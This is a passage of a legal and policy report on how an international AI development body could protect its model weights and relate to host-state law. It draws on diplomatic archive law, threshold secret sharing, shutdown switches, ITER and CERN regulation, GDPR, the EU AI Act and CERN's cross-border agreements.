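If a thief copied an AI development body's weights and offered them to the host's intelligence service, the host would have to refuse them. Lord Mance quoted with approval a diplomatic law textbook's statement that a host must return stolen archives immediately and may not use them for any purpose. The host would also have to take reasonable steps to prevent private theft. In 1980 the International Court of Justice found that Iran had failed to protect the archives of the US embassy in Tehran when it did not stop militants from occupying the building. Foreign governments are among the likely thieves, and the Lieber Institute's *Hacking International Organizations* (2021) notes that states, among others, can hack organizations' electronic data.

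If the thief posted the weights online, the host could argue that the protection had ended. Lord Sumption's test was whether anyone who cared to know could freely obtain the document. A sale to one company would not meet it, but a public download link probably would. This reasoning suits a cable better than a model. One more reader makes no difference once the world has read a cable, but a government with large data centres could do far more with leaked weights than most people who downloaded them. A treaty could therefore require members not to run leaked copies, even after publication.

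Lord Sumption left open whether someone who published a stolen document could then rely on its publication. The founders should settle this too, because a host could otherwise have its agents leak the weights and then use them like everyone else.

A company or government that runs a model on its own computers holds a copy of the weights with the organization's authority, unlike a customer who uses the model over the internet. Under the reasoning in the Tin Council case, a copy shared with that authority would lose its protection. CERN's wording is broader because it covers documents that belong to the organization, no matter who holds them. Any licence to run the model this way should therefore provide that every copy remains the organization's property and that the licensee must delete it on request.

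Lord Sumption's control test might also help, but he mentioned only documents sent to another part of the same government and declined to say what terms would be enough. The organization would have better evidence of control if the licensee's copy stopped working once the organization withdrew a decryption key.

Weights on a contractor's server are harder to protect, even though the Slovenian case shows that archives can be inviolable on someone else's premises. Slovenia argued that a document loses its protection when it goes to a third party. The EU judges did not reject that argument, but held that a national central bank is not a third party because it and the ECB belong to one closely integrated system. A private company that trains models under contract has no comparable tie to the organization, so the organization would have to rely on wording like CERN's and on its ownership of the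 weights.

International organizations already store a great deal of information in this way. According to InterPARES Trust (2017), the United Nations Development Programme moved 22,000 staff email accounts, holding 80 terabytes of data, to the cloud. Marelli (2024) warns that laws around the world let governments order service providers to disclose customers' data in national security or criminal cases, and that many of these laws can apply to humanitarian organizations' data. Under the US CLOUD Act of 2018, a provider subject to American jurisdiction may have to produce data it stores abroad.

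A provider that refused such an order for model weights would risk penalties, and the organization might not know about the order. The treaty could require member governments to send these requests to the organization instead, and the contract could require the provider to raise the treaty in court. The weights would be safer still if the provider could not decrypt them, but a company training the model has to work with them unencrypted.

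### Data embassies

A data embassy is a government's data and computers kept in another country, which promises not to interfere with them. Estonia, which depends heavily on digital public records, signed an agreement with Luxembourg in June 2017 to keep copies of important databases in a Luxembourg government data centre. The two governments borrowed ideas from diplomatic law, but they wrote a separate treaty because a server room is not an ordinary embassy. The treaty makes the premises inviolable, so Luxembourg's officials need Estonia's approval to enter. Monaco made a similar arrangement with Luxembourg in 2021.

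The International Committee of the Red Cross has also made an agreement with Luxembourg to support its Delegation for Cyberspace. *Inviolability in the digital era* examines that agreement and distinguishes a data centre that an organization owns or entirely controls from one that belongs to a third party. An AI development body that rented part of a building would want an agreement that covered its equipment and data as well as the room.

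Saudi Arabia has proposed a more commercial version. A draft law published for consultation in April 2025 offered several arrangements, from a data centre for one foreign government's exclusive use to ordinary commercial hosting in which a chosen foreign country's law would govern the customer's data. A guest relying only on such a law would have less security than Estonia has, because the host can repeal the law without the guest's consent.

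An AI development body could use a data embassy to keep a backup of its weights outside its main host states. But Estonia's data embassy in Luxembourg is only weak evidence that this would work in a crisis, because Luxembourg has little to gain from reading Estonia's land register, while almost any government would gain from having the world's most capable AI model.

### Six shares out of nine

Encryption could make the weights useless to a host that ignored the law. Forethought proposes splitting the encrypted weights among the founders and requiring two-thirds of the founders to agree before the weights are decrypted. With nine founders, six would have to agree, so any four could prevent decryption. The United States would hold only one of the nine parts, despite having a majority of the votes. This rule is in Forethought's table of proposals but not in its draft treaty, so the founders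 would have to add it to the treaty.

Forethought does not specify a method. An obvious choice is threshold secret sharing, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. The organization would encrypt the weights with a short secret key and then divide the key, which is much easier to divide and store than terabytes of weights.

For example, suppose the key is 7 and any two of three people should be able to recover it. The organization picks a random line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as 7 + 3x, and gives the three people its heights at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 10, 13 and 16. Any two of them can draw the line through their points and see that it crosses the axis at 7. One person alone has only one point, and a line through it could cross the axis anywhere.

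For six shares out of nine, the organization uses a curve that six points determine:

f(x) = s + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³ + a₄x⁴ + a₅x⁵ (mod p)

Here s is the key, a₁ to a₅ are secret random numbers, and p is a prime number larger than the key. "Mod p" means keeping only the remainder after dividing by p. The founders have numbers from 1 to 9, and founder i receives the share f(i). Any six founders can recover the key with this formula:

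s = Σᵢ f(i) × Πⱼ≠ᵢ [ j / (j − i) ] (mod p)

The sum (Σ) runs over the six founders taking part, and for each of them the product (Π) runs over the other five. Division here means multiplying by the divisor's inverse modulo p. Five shares reveal nothing about the key, because for every possible key exactly one curve fits both that key and all five shares.

A host that seized the encrypted drives and already had its own share of the key would still need five more shares. The founders should keep their shares in their own countries, since a single search could recover the key if all nine were in a safe at headquarters. The Tin Council case suggests that a share might stop being the organization's document when a member government receives it, so the treaty should state that it still belongs to the organization's archives.

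The threshold has political drawbacks. The five founders that already share intelligence would need only one more government to reach it. Six founders could decrypt the weights without the United States if they had a copy of the encrypted file, which Washington might find hard to accept. The organization could lose three shares and still recover the key, but if it lost a fourth, no one could decrypt the weights.

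### While the model is running

Secret sharing protects weights in storage, but chips normally need the weights unencrypted to train or run a model. During training, thousands of chips may update the weights continuously for months, so the founders would have to approve decryption at the start and leave the weights exposed for the whole run. The weights of a model that served customers around the clock would always be exposed. Anyone who controlled the machines could try to copy the weights from memory.

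Some chips can keep data encrypted until it reaches a protected area inside the processor. This makes copying harder for an ordinary data centre employee, but a government with skilled engineers and physical control of the machines might still defeat it. Other cryptographic methods keep data encrypted even during calculation, but they are far too slow for training the largest models. The threshold would therefore work best for backups and for models that the organization had decided not to use. A host that wanted the weights could wait until a training run was nearly finished.

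The shutdown switches that Forethought wants every founder to have would help during this period. If a founder used a switch in time, the machines would lose the unencrypted weights in their working memory. Restarting the model from the encrypted copies would then require six founders to agree. The organization would also have to encrypt its checkpoints, or the host could restart the model from one of them.

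A switch is useful only if the founders learn about a takeover before the host copies the weights and the signal reaches the machines. A host could cut the connection first. The designers could make the chips stop unless they received a fresh authorization every few hours, so that cutting the connection would also stop the model. The host's engineers might eventually remove the mechanism or move the weights to other chips, but the other founders would have some time to respond.

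Forethought does not specify whether one founder could use the switch alone. If so, any of the nine governments could halt the project, perhaps to gain leverage in an unrelated trade dispute. If several had to agree, the host might finish copying the weights while they talked. A compromise would let any founder stop the machines for a day but require six to keep them off for longer. The treaty should also state that using the switch is lawful, because a host might otherwise treat it as sabotage when a foreign government shuts down a data centre on its soil.

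## Which host-state laws would apply inside the site

An inviolable site is still part of the host's territory, so the host's laws, including those on theft, fire safety and pollution, would normally apply inside the data centre. Under its criminal law, the host could treat the use of a shutdown switch as sabotage. Inviolability and immunity mostly limit how the authorities can enforce these laws.

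Diplomats are in a similar position. A diplomat who speeds breaks local law, but a local court cannot fine her for it. If her government waives her immunity, the court can convict her, because the speed limit applied to her all along.

The United Nations (1947) headquarters agreement with the United States follows the same approach. Section 7 applies federal, state and local law in the headquarters district in Manhattan unless the agreement or the UN's convention on immunities provides otherwise. Section 9 requires American officials to have the Secretary-General's consent to enter the district on official business. A theft in the building is therefore a crime under New York law, but detectives need consent to investigate it there.

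The CERN Protocol has no general clause like Section 7, but Article 14 requires CERN to co-operate with the authorities to "facilitate" the administration of justice and the observance of laws on police, public health, workplace safety and the environment. An inspector could argue that this duty assumes the laws apply to CERN. CERN could reply that a duty to co-operate leaves room for negotiation and is less strict than a duty to obey every regulation. The inspector could not settle the dispute by entering the site or suing CERN, but the government could take the dispute to arbitration.

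The founders of an AI development body would need to decide, for each field of law, whether the host's rules apply and what the authorities may do about a breach.

### Internal rules that displace local law

Section 8 of the UN agreement lets the organization make regulations for the headquarters district that are necessary for its work. An American law that conflicts with one of these regulations does not apply there. If the United States objects that the UN has exceeded its power, three arbitrators decide the dispute. The UN's regulation applies until they do. The American authorities may still reasonably apply their fire protection rules.

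The UN can expel people who break its regulations, but any further punishment has to come from American law. The UN has made few regulations under Section 8, on matters such as social security and limits on damages.

An AI development body could do much more with such a clause. If the host's legislature limited the size of training runs, the body could adopt a regulation allowing larger ones and continue training while the arbitrators considered the case. They might well rule against the body, but a training run could finish before they did.

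The arbitrators would have to ask whether the regulation was necessary for the body's functions. A rule exempting the canteen from hygiene inspections would be hard to defend, but one allowing larger training runs would be easier to defend if the treaty gave the body the task of building the most capable models.

A host would probably notice this problem during negotiations and ask for an exception for AI safety, like the UN agreement's exception for fire. One solution would be for the body's rules to prevail immediately on internal matters, such as access badges and office hours, and for the host's rules to prevail during a dispute about anything that could endanger people outside the site.

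### French nuclear law at ITER

The members of ITER, the fusion project in France, are China, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea, the United States and the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom). The ITER Agreement, published with the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 17 November 2006 on Provisional Application of the Agreement* (2006), gives the organization the immunities it needs for its functions. But Article 14 requires it to observe French law on subjects including nuclear safety, workplace safety, licensing and environmental protection. Under Article 12, the immunities do not reduce this duty.

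ITER's Director-General is responsible for safety and for obtaining the necessary permits. Decisions by ITER's governing council on matters related to Article 14 require the agreement of Euratom, the official "Host Party". As the ITER Organization explains, France is not directly a party to the ITER Agreement, so it made a separate headquarters agreement with the organization.

An annex to that agreement provides for inspections. According to the text reproduced by the Assemblée nationale, the French authorities draw up inspection programmes in agreement with the Director-General. Each programme sets a minimum and maximum number of inspections, both planned and unannounced. The version published by the Sénat sets the range for nuclear safety at five to ten a year. Inspections that the Director-General requests, or that follow the discovery of an anomaly, do not count towards the maximum.

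The regulator also controls when ITER may take certain steps. France authorized the nuclear installation by decree in November 2012, after two and a half years of work by both sides, according to PPPL's *French Regulators Give ITER Go-Ahead* (2012). In November 2013 the French nuclear safety authority, ASN, set a "hold point", a stage the project cannot pass without ASN's approval. The ITER Organization's *Tokamak assembly hold point* explains that engineers must satisfy ASN on certain safety questions before welding together the first two sections of the vacuum vessel, the steel chamber for the fusion reaction. Welding the sections is practically irreversible.

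ITER expected approval on 1 February 2022, but the French regulator, ASN, postponed it, according to the American Nuclear Society's *French regulator puts ITER tokamak welding on hold*. At the end of 2025, three of the vessel's nine sectors were in position, and ASNR, ASN's successor, said assembly still could not begin without authorization. The regulator caused only part of the delay. ITER also had to repair sectors with incorrect dimensions and corrosion in their cooling systems, and according to ASNR's *ASN Annual report 2024*, the regulator was waiting for ITER's evidence on design changes.

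ITER has had more success asking the regulator to adapt the rules. French law classed the vacuum vessel as nuclear pressure equipment, a category designed for ordinary reactors. On 14 April 2026 ASNR agreed to exempt the vessel from the pressure rules. According to the ITER Organization's *Key ruling on ITER vessel strengthens fit-for-purpose fusion regulatory approach* (2026), it did so because electromagnetic forces, rather than coolant pressure, determine the vessel's design. ASNR's *Décision nº 2026-DC-042 de l’Autorité de sûreté nucléaire et de radioprotection* (2026) cites the annex to the headquarters agreement as part of its legal basis.

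The ITER Agreement does not clearly allow a French court to fine the organization for breaking these laws. Article 12 preserves the duty to comply but does not remove ITER's own immunity, which only a unanimous council vote can waive. The regulator can avoid this problem by withholding its next approval, which requires neither a court nor the police.

An AI development body could have hold points before it starts a training run above a certain size, connects a new model to the internet or releases a model's weights. Releasing weights is irreversible because nobody can recall copies that other people have downloaded.

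The founders should be careful about copying all of Article 14, because it also covers "protection from acts of malevolence", such as sabotage. Under the same wording, the host could set the rules for protecting the weights from theft, and its inspectors might need to know exactly how that protection worked. The other founders would then be giving this information to the government best placed to take the weights.

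### CERN's certified rules

CERN has a different arrangement with the French and Swiss regulators, under the tripartite agreement of 15 November 2010. ASN noted that this agreement gave the host states a common legal basis for monitoring the whole site. Under the draft that CERN (2010) put to its Council, CERN writes its own rules and submits them to the two regulators. The regulators take CERN's operating needs into account and certify the rules if they provide guarantees equivalent to those of national law.

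The three parties meet at least twice a year. CERN presents its safety documents for certification, and the regulators approve its methods for estimating how much radiation reaches its staff and the surrounding area. CERN must report any significant event immediately. It also needs national permits to import or export radioactive material, but it can move the material freely within its own site.

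All three parties agree in advance on the dates and topics of the regulators' visits to CERN, with additional visits "if circumstances so dictate". A letter after each visit records the findings. CERN must respond to any observations or requests, but the agreement does not expressly require it to comply with them.

The safety agreement also preserves each host's right to take security measures under its own agreement with CERN. These may include "requesting" that CERN suspend its facilities. The signed French text, in the Swiss Federal Council's *Accord entre le Conseil fédéral suisse, le Gouvernement de la République française* (2011), uses the equivalent word, *demande*. To order a shutdown, a host would have to rely on the disputed security clauses in its own agreement with CERN. Disputes about the safety agreement go first to the president of CERN's Council and then to a single arbitrator.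 Any party can end the safety agreement with three years' notice.

| | ITER | CERN |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the safety rules | French law | CERN's own rules, certified by both hosts as equivalent to national law |
| Routine inspections | Five to ten a year for nuclear safety, some possibly unannounced | Visits with agreed dates and topics |
| Extra inspections | After an anomaly, or at the Director-General's request | If circumstances require |
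| Main power to stop work | Withholding an authorization | Requesting a suspension on security grounds |

ITER's arrangement gives the regulator more power, while CERN's gives the organization more influence over the rules. CERN's could suit an AI laboratory whose methods changed faster than legislation, because the laboratory could revise its own rules and have them certified again. But agreeing on the date of a visit in advance, as under CERN's arrangement, would give a laboratory time to hide a problem. An AI development body could combine CERN's certified rules with ITER's unannounced inspections and hold points.

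### Building permits, water and power

Planning law largely applies before a building exists, so the local authority could refuse an AI development body permission to build a data centre before there were any premises for a treaty to make inviolable. The body might claim that its treaty exempted it from needing a permit, but its builders and electricity supplier would be ordinary companies subject to the host state's law, and would probably refuse to start work without one.

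The ITER Agreement requires the organization to follow French law on licensing and environmental protection. The organization has the legal capacity to obtain licences, and the Director-General must obtain its permits, with help from the French state where necessary. A host state could similarly help an AI development body obtain permits, and set a deadline for deciding on them, without exempting the body from the law.

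In the United States, the decision may be up to a county. The US Foreign Missions Act generally leaves state and local law on zoning, land use, health and safety in place. Congress wrote it for foreign governments' missions, but the Secretary of State can extend it to international organizations. The UN's headquarters agreement makes the federal government ultimately responsible when state or city authorities fail to carry out their obligations under the agreement. A similar clause would let an AI development body hold the federal government responsible if a county broke the treaty, but it would help with permits only if the treaty included obligations on permits.

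Environmental limits still matter once the data centre is running, because its backup generators pollute the air and its cooling system may take water from a river that farmers also use. An inspector who was refused entry could still measure air pollution at the fence or check the water company's records of how much the site used.

Under the United Nations agreement, the Secretary-General gives passes to city and state employees so that they can inspect, repair and move pipes, cables and sewers in the headquarters district. A data centre could give similar passes to people who read its water meters and test its exhaust, without letting them into the computer halls. The treaty could also require the data centre to publish its water and energy use.

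### Staff rules and the ILO tribunal

International organizations usually employ people under their own staff rules instead of local employment law. ITER's council approved its staff regulations, which cover contracts, leave and appeals, according to the ITER Organization's *Rules and regulations*. French workplace safety law still applies because Article 14 includes it. An ITER engineer could therefore rely on French law if a crane was unsafe, but ITER's own regulations would determine her holiday entitlement.

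CERN and its officials do not pay compulsory contributions to national social security, provided that CERN gives its officials equivalent cover. Contractors' employees generally remain under local employment law, even if they work beside CERN's staff. If an AI development body used private companies to build its models, engineers on the same project could have different pensions and dismissal rights.

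If a CERN official has a dispute about her contract, the Protocol requires CERN to submit it to the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization (ILO) or a similar international tribunal. The ILO's tribunal in Geneva hears complaints against dozens of organizations. An employee must normally use the organization's internal appeals first and then file a complaint within 90 days of the final decision. The judges can overturn a dismissal or award compensation, and neither side can appeal their ruling to a national court.

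The tribunal helps employees, and under the reasoning in *Waite and Kennedy* it also helps the organization preserve its immunity in Europe. But it mostly applies the organization's own rules, so it cannot fill every gap in them. Suppose an engineer told the host's regulator that a model had failed a safety test, and the AI development body dismissed her for disclosing secrets. National whistleblower laws might not help her before the tribunal, so the body's staff rules should expressly allow such reports and forbid punishing staff who make them.

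### Personal data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people rights over information about them, such as the right to ask for its deletion. These rights can cause difficulties for AI developers, which train models on large amounts of text containing personal details. In 2023 OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from Italy for about a month after the country's data protection authority objected to how the company handled personal data.

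CERN maintains that its immunities exempt it from national and EU data protection law, including the GDPR. It follows internal rules based on principles common in its member states, and has a data privacy adviser. Disputes go through its internal procedures or, where necessary, arbitration. CERN also cites European Commission guidance to argue that it is exempt from the Commission's standard contractual clauses, which are template terms for transferring personal data out of the EU.

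CERN also relies on Guidelines 3/2018 from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities. The guidelines state that the GDPR does not affect international law on the immunities of international organizations, but they do not say that the GDPR never applies to these organizations. It might apply even though no regulator could enforce it. In practice this would often make no difference, but an organization that waived its immunity could find that it had been breaking the law for years.

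The guidelines also state that companies and public bodies subject to the GDPR must comply with it when they exchange data with an international organization. German authorities could therefore stop a German hospital from sending patient records to an AI development body, even if they had no power over the body itself. The body would probably have to promise strong privacy protections to obtain the data.

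### Whether the EU AI Act would apply

The EU AI Act regulates AI systems and general-purpose AI models. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. An AI development body in the Netherlands or Germany would therefore need to know whether it counted as a provider.

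The wording of the EU AI Act suggests that it would apply to an international AI development body that put a model on the EU market. Under the Act, a provider can be a company, a public authority, an agency or any "other body" (AGORA, *EU AI Act*, 2024, an unofficial copy of the text). The Act covers providers that put general-purpose models on the EU market wherever they are based and whether or not they charge, so it could apply to a body with all its computers in Virginia.

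Article 2(4) of the EU's AI Act exempts international organizations only when they use AI systems under agreements with the EU or its members on law enforcement and judicial co-operation, and only if they adequately protect people's rights. The exemption refers to organizations "falling within the scope" of the Act, which implies that the Act can apply to them in other situations. The explanatory recital in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* mentions foreign partners that exchange information and evidence, which is very different from building models. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, which amended the Act in July 2026, changed other parts of Article 2 but not paragraph 4.

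Other exclusions could help the body more. The Act does not apply to models developed and put into service solely for scientific research, or to AI systems used exclusively for defence or national security. It also excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The body could probably train and test a very dangerous model in an EU data centre without breaking the Act, as long as it did not put the model on the market or into service.

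If the Act did apply, the body could still claim immunity from a fine or a demand for access to its model, but EU law makes this claim less secure. When a treaty conflicts with EU law, EU law protects it only if the member state made it before joining the EU (or before 1958, for the original members). If the Netherlands promised the body an exemption from the AI Act in a new treaty, the Commission could take the Netherlands to the EU's Court of Justice, as it did Slovenia over the central bank's files. The Netherlands might then have to break either the treaty or EU law.

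The founders could avoid this conflict by having the EU join the treaty. Euratom joined the ITER agreement, and the European Commission noted in its 2006 decision that Euratom's agreements bind its institutions. The EU would presumably ask for a say in the body's safety rules in return.

A company that sold access to the body's model in the EU would have no immunity of its own. If the company built a chatbot on the model and sold it under its own name, it would be the chatbot's provider. If it sold a chatbot that the body had built, it would probably be a distributor, which has fewer duties, and national authorities could order it to stop selling an unsafe product. A company that passed on only the model's weights would be harder to classify, because the EU AI Act's definitions of importer and distributor mention AI systems but not models.

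The body could try to avoid the Act by excluding the EU market in its licence. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a company that nevertheless built the model into a product for the EU could itself count as the model's provider. The company would then need to document how the model was trained, which it could hardly do without the body's help.

For products that the Act classes as high-risk, such as some medical devices, the July 2026 amendment requires the manufacturer and the model's supplier to agree in writing on the information and technical access the manufacturer needs. A manufacturer that could not get this agreement would probably buy from another developer. The EU could therefore influence the body through its customers even if it could not collect a fine.

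### Who would regulate the developer

Critics could reasonably object that an AI development body would have less outside supervision than a private company. Member governments would supervise it through their votes, but they would also be paying for its models and might be competing with other countries to build them first. CERN's position on the GDPR shows that an organization can claim to be its own regulator even where detailed public law exists.

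The founders could answer this objection by choosing an arrangement like ITER's or CERN's. ITER is good evidence that immunity and strict regulation are compatible, because a French regulator has delayed a project that seven powerful members are paying for. CERN is weaker evidence, since its agreement relies more on co-operation than on powers to stop work.

However, both arrangements depend on detailed national rules that existed before the treaty. France already had nuclear safety law for ITER to follow, and the French and Swiss regulators could compare CERN's rules with their own. By contrast, the United States has no general federal law requiring a licence to train a large model, and the EU AI Act does not cover most work before release. A promise to obey the host's AI law might therefore commit the body to very little. The founders would need to write the most important safety rules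 into the treaty, including which steps require approval and which test results would block approval.

They would also have to decide whose regulator to trust. A host could delay an approval to gain leverage over the other members, or overlook a danger because it wanted the model. A joint inspectorate from several founding countries would make both less likely. France and Switzerland have a similar arrangement at CERN, which they can visit together. The inspectorate could examine test results and watch engineers run the model, but it should not be allowed to copy the weights.

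## Sites in more than one country: CERN and other cases

Forethought proposes that an AI development body split its computing power between the United States and other founding countries. The body would then need several host agreements, and each host's police, courts and regulators would have power over part of it. CERN has had two hosts since 1965, when it outgrew its Swiss site and expanded into France.

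### How CERN came to lie across a border

CERN began on 40 hectares at Meyrin, in the canton of Geneva, beside the French border. The 1955 agreement with Switzerland set its legal status there. In the 1960s its physicists wanted to add a pair of rings in which proton beams would collide. According to André Monteil's 1966 report to the French Senate, the rings could only go on the French side for technical reasons, so France leased CERN another 40 hectares.

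This took three legal instruments, all signed on 13 September 1965. According to Google Arts & Culture, the first was a lease that let CERN use the land. The second was a convention in which France and Switzerland agreed whose laws and officers would operate where. The third was an agreement between France and CERN that gave CERN roughly the same legal status on the French land as the 1955 agreement had given it on the Swiss land.

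The French status agreement was revised after less than seven years. The original covered only the leased land, which was fenced and had no entrance from France, according to Google Arts & Culture's *Signature France-CERN Conseil Juin 1972*. CERN then decided to build a much larger accelerator, mostly in France and with French entrances. The revised agreement of 16 June 1972 extended CERN's status to all French territory. Taittinger reports that the drafters also took account of the Swiss rules, to avoid awkward differences between the French and Swiss sides.

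The French agreement lets CERN make internal regulations for its site and commits France to protecting the site and keeping order there. The Swiss agreement, *Accord entre le Conseil Fédéral Suisse et l’Organisation Européenne pour la Recherche* (1955), has no article on either point, although the Swiss government accepts that it has a responsibility for CERN's security.

CERN does not own the ground under its main sites. The canton of Geneva provides the Swiss land under building-right contracts, which under Swiss law let one party own buildings on another's land. The French state leases CERN the French land. In 1971 the French parliament authorized an exceptional procedure so that the state could acquire the new plots in time.

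France hosts 517 of CERN's 625 hectares, or 82.7%, according to Hugues Saury's 2018 report to the French Senate. This figure exaggerates France's importance, because most of the researchers and almost all the administrators work at Meyrin, the only site that crosses the border, and slightly less than half of Meyrin is French. An AI development body should measure a host's share by what the host could stop or copy rather than by land area, since a small building with the only complete set of model weights might matter more than a hall full of chips.

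The two hosts also gave each other some control over CERN's property. CERN cannot transfer the French lease or its buildings in France without Switzerland's consent, which Switzerland may refuse only for an important reason. If CERN closed and Switzerland had to wind it up, Swiss officials would have to respect France's preferential rights under the lease. If either country ended its agreement with CERN, the convention between the two countries would end on the same day.

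### Police and courts on the two sides

The 1965 convention, in the current text published by the Conseil fédéral suisse, starts from the rule that Swiss law applies on the Swiss part of the site and French law on the French part, subject to CERN's agreements with the two countries. Each country's officers may act only on their own side.

The rule would be awkward if a thief could escape by crossing a car park. At Meyrin, Saury notes, there is no physical border, only three markers. The convention therefore lets officers cross in urgent cases. If somebody commits an offence on the Swiss side and runs to the French side, the procedure is as follows:

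1. Swiss police may follow, arrest the suspect and seize stolen goods or evidence.
2. They hand the suspect and the goods to French officers, and Switzerland must inform France immediately.
3. The ordinary rules on extradition and legal assistance then apply. France may hold the suspect for 48 hours while it waits for a Swiss request.

Swiss officers on the French side act under Swiss law and may use their weapons only in self-defence. If they damage something, the victim sues in the Swiss courts. The same rules apply in reverse to French officers on the Swiss side. They also apply to officers of either country whom CERN's Director-General urgently asks to protect the site.

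These powers do not override CERN's rights under its host agreements, including the ban on entering its buildings without consent. They also cover only part of the site. In letters published as *Echange de lettres des 18 juin/5 juillet 1973 entre la Suisse et la France*, the two governments excluded the land that France leased to CERN in December 1972 for the larger accelerator. On that land, each country's police stop at the border, as they ordinarily would.

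In criminal cases, by contrast, a French citizen who commits an offence on the Swiss side is tried in a French court under French law, and a Swiss citizen who commits one on the French side is tried in a Swiss court. The convention has no special rule for people of other nationalities, so the law of the country where the offence took place presumably applies to them.

An AI development body should not copy the nationality rule. If an American engineer stole weights from a data centre in the Netherlands, American prosecutors would handle the case under that rule. Their government might have received the stolen weights, or might have less interest in a conviction than the Dutch government. France and Switzerland could accept the rule because neither expected to gain from a theft at a physics laboratory.

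The power to seize evidence across the border would also be risky, because a host that suspected a crime could use it to collect storage drives as evidence from another host's territory. The founders could allow urgent arrests but leave all data to the host where it is held, or to a joint team.

### The painter who crossed the road

Contractors' employees at CERN were subject to the labour law of whichever country they were working in at the time. CERN's *Towards a new approach to the labour law applicable to contractors' personnel* (2010) gives the example of a painter who paints a wall in a restaurant, then crosses the road to paint a door at the computer centre and comes under the other country's labour law, with different working hours, leave and public holidays. CERN had about a hundred service contracts, so this was a regular nuisance for employers, labour inspectors and workers.

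A group from CERN and the two governments started work on the problem in 2004. On 18 October 2010 the three parties signed an agreement, and France and Switzerland amended their 1965 convention to match. Under the new rule, the law of the country where CERN expects the larger part of the work to take place covers the whole contract. If CERN expects 60% of the work to be on the Swiss side, Swiss rules apply to the contractor's staff on both sides.

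CERN makes the estimate before it invites bids. The criteria, which the Assemblée nationale describes as objective and quantifiable, include the location of the jobs, the number and length of the tasks, and the number or floor area of the rooms involved. The result applies for the whole contract, including any renewals, even if the work later shifts to the other side of the border.

The rule covers only working time, leave, minimum pay, temporary work, health and safety, the protection of pregnant women and young people, and discrimination. Hiring, dismissal and staff representation stay under the ordinary rules. The scheme does not apply to a subcontractor that works on only one side of the border. Labour inspectors from either country may visit the whole area the scheme covers and follow their own procedures. The country whose law governs the contract prosecutes violations.

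CERN expected ratification to take about another year. Sénat's *Projet de loi autorisant l’approbation du protocole d’amendement de la Convention* (2013) records that the French Senate did not approve the amendment until 25 June 2013, four days after the Swiss parliament. The amendment entered into force on 15 January 2014. France and Switzerland, though on friendly terms, had therefore needed about ten years to settle questions such as a painter's holiday entitlement. They had to give up part of a principle that states guard closely, and the European Commission had to examine the text. An AI development body that left such questions until after it opened could train several generations of models before they were settled.

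### Which fire brigade may come

The 1965 negotiators considered police but overlooked fire and rescue services. A French crew could help on the Swiss side as part of a joint operation, but no rule covered a crew that came alone. The gap became harder to ignore after CERN started the Large Hadron Collider, its 27-kilometre underground accelerator, in September 2008. In December 2013 CERN's Director-General wrote to the French ambassador in Geneva to propose a legal framework.

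On 8 December 2016, France, Switzerland and CERN signed an agreement on emergency response at CERN. According to the Swiss Federal Council, it entered into force on 15 August 2017. The agreement covers the whole fenced site and the underground installations, and fills a gap in the Swiss host agreement concerning fires. If a serious accident or fire requires immediate action and endangers people or a host state's security, emergency crews may enter on their own initiative but must tell CERN without delay. The agreement treats the Director-General as having consented to their entry.

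CERN directs the operation unless a host takes over. A host takes command if it considers that the emergency endangers its security, and CERN can ask the host to take over if CERN cannot cope. The host may also take over for other reasons, as long as it informs CERN immediately. Since the agreement does not limit those reasons, CERN's command depends largely on the host's goodwill.

The party in command must consult the others and take their views into account. The English translation in the United Nations' *Agreement between the Swiss Federal Council, the Government of the French Republic* (2016) contains a stray "not", so it requires CERN to consult when it is not in command. Only the French text is authentic. Each party pays its own costs. The parties waive claims against each other for material damage, except damage that a rescuer causes intentionally or through serious negligence. If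 a crew damages an outsider's property, the party in command compensates the owner.

The waiver would prevent an AI development body from recovering its losses from the host if firefighters flooded a computer hall and destroyed chips worth hundreds of millions of dollars. The body would need insurance, or crews who had trained in the building and knew how to fight a fire there without water. CERN's agreement provides for joint exercises and advance visits, and Saury reports that the services now train together every six months.

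The 1965 convention also had to be amended before French or Swiss crews could cross the border alone. Bruno Fuchs's 2019 report to the National Assembly explains that the amendment and the three-way agreement formed a single framework. The amendment took effect only on 31 October 2019, almost six years after the Director-General's letter.

There is little experience with the rules. Geneva's fire service came to the site seven times in 2016 and 2017, five of them for bomb disposal, and never at CERN's request. In those two years, neither country's crews replaced the other's on the other country's territory.

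### Other organizations with several sites

CERN's founders expected a host's position to differ from that of other members. The CERN Convention, reproduced in Lawreader's *Verdrag tot oprichting van een Europese Organisatie voor kernphysisch onderzoek*, requires CERN's agreements with countries that host its laboratories to cover the "special relations" between CERN and those countries, as well as CERN's immunities. CERN Courier's *New protocol accords CERN wider international status* (2004) presented the later Protocol as a way for CERN to catch up with ESA and the European Southern Observatory (ESO), which already had international status in all their member states. But the host agreements take precedence over the Protocol, so it has the least effect in the two countries where CERN has its accelerators.

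ESA has its headquarters in Paris and establishments in the Netherlands, Germany, Italy, Spain, Belgium and the United Kingdom. Annex I of its convention applies in all of them, and local agreements add detail. Its launch site, the spaceport at Kourou in French Guiana, belongs to the French space agency CNES, though ESA paid for and owns launch facilities there. Annex I applies at Kourou because French Guiana is part of France, but ESA uses the spaceport under separate agreements with France, and French authorities control launch safety. ESA therefore has much the same immunities at Kourou as at Noordwijk in the Netherlands, but it depends far more on its host to operate at Kourou.

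The IAEA has laboratories at Seibersdorf, near Vienna, and in Monaco. Its 1959 agreement on immunities binds only the states that have accepted it, and its headquarters agreement with Austria and separate arrangements with Monaco set out the details. The SKA Observatory has its headquarters in England and is building two large radio telescopes, one in Western Australia and one in South Africa. Its founding convention, in force since January 2021, has a protocol on immunities that binds every member, and each of the three host countries also has its own agreement with the Observatory. National agencies in Australia and South Africa provide the sites and much of the local workforce.

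A protocol shared by member states can matter little when an organization's facilities are outside those states, as with ESO. Its headquarters are in Germany, and its member states share a protocol, published by the UK Government as the *Multilateral Protocol on the Privileges and Immunities of the European Organization for Astronomical Research in the Southern Hemisphere*. But its observatories are in Chile, which is not a member. The protocol's preamble leaves ESO's status there to an agreement with the Chilean government, so the telescopes' legal protection depends on a single bilateral treaty.

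| Organization | Main sites | Are the immunities uniform? |
|---|---|---|
| CERN | Switzerland, France | No. Each host has its own agreement, though the two are similar |
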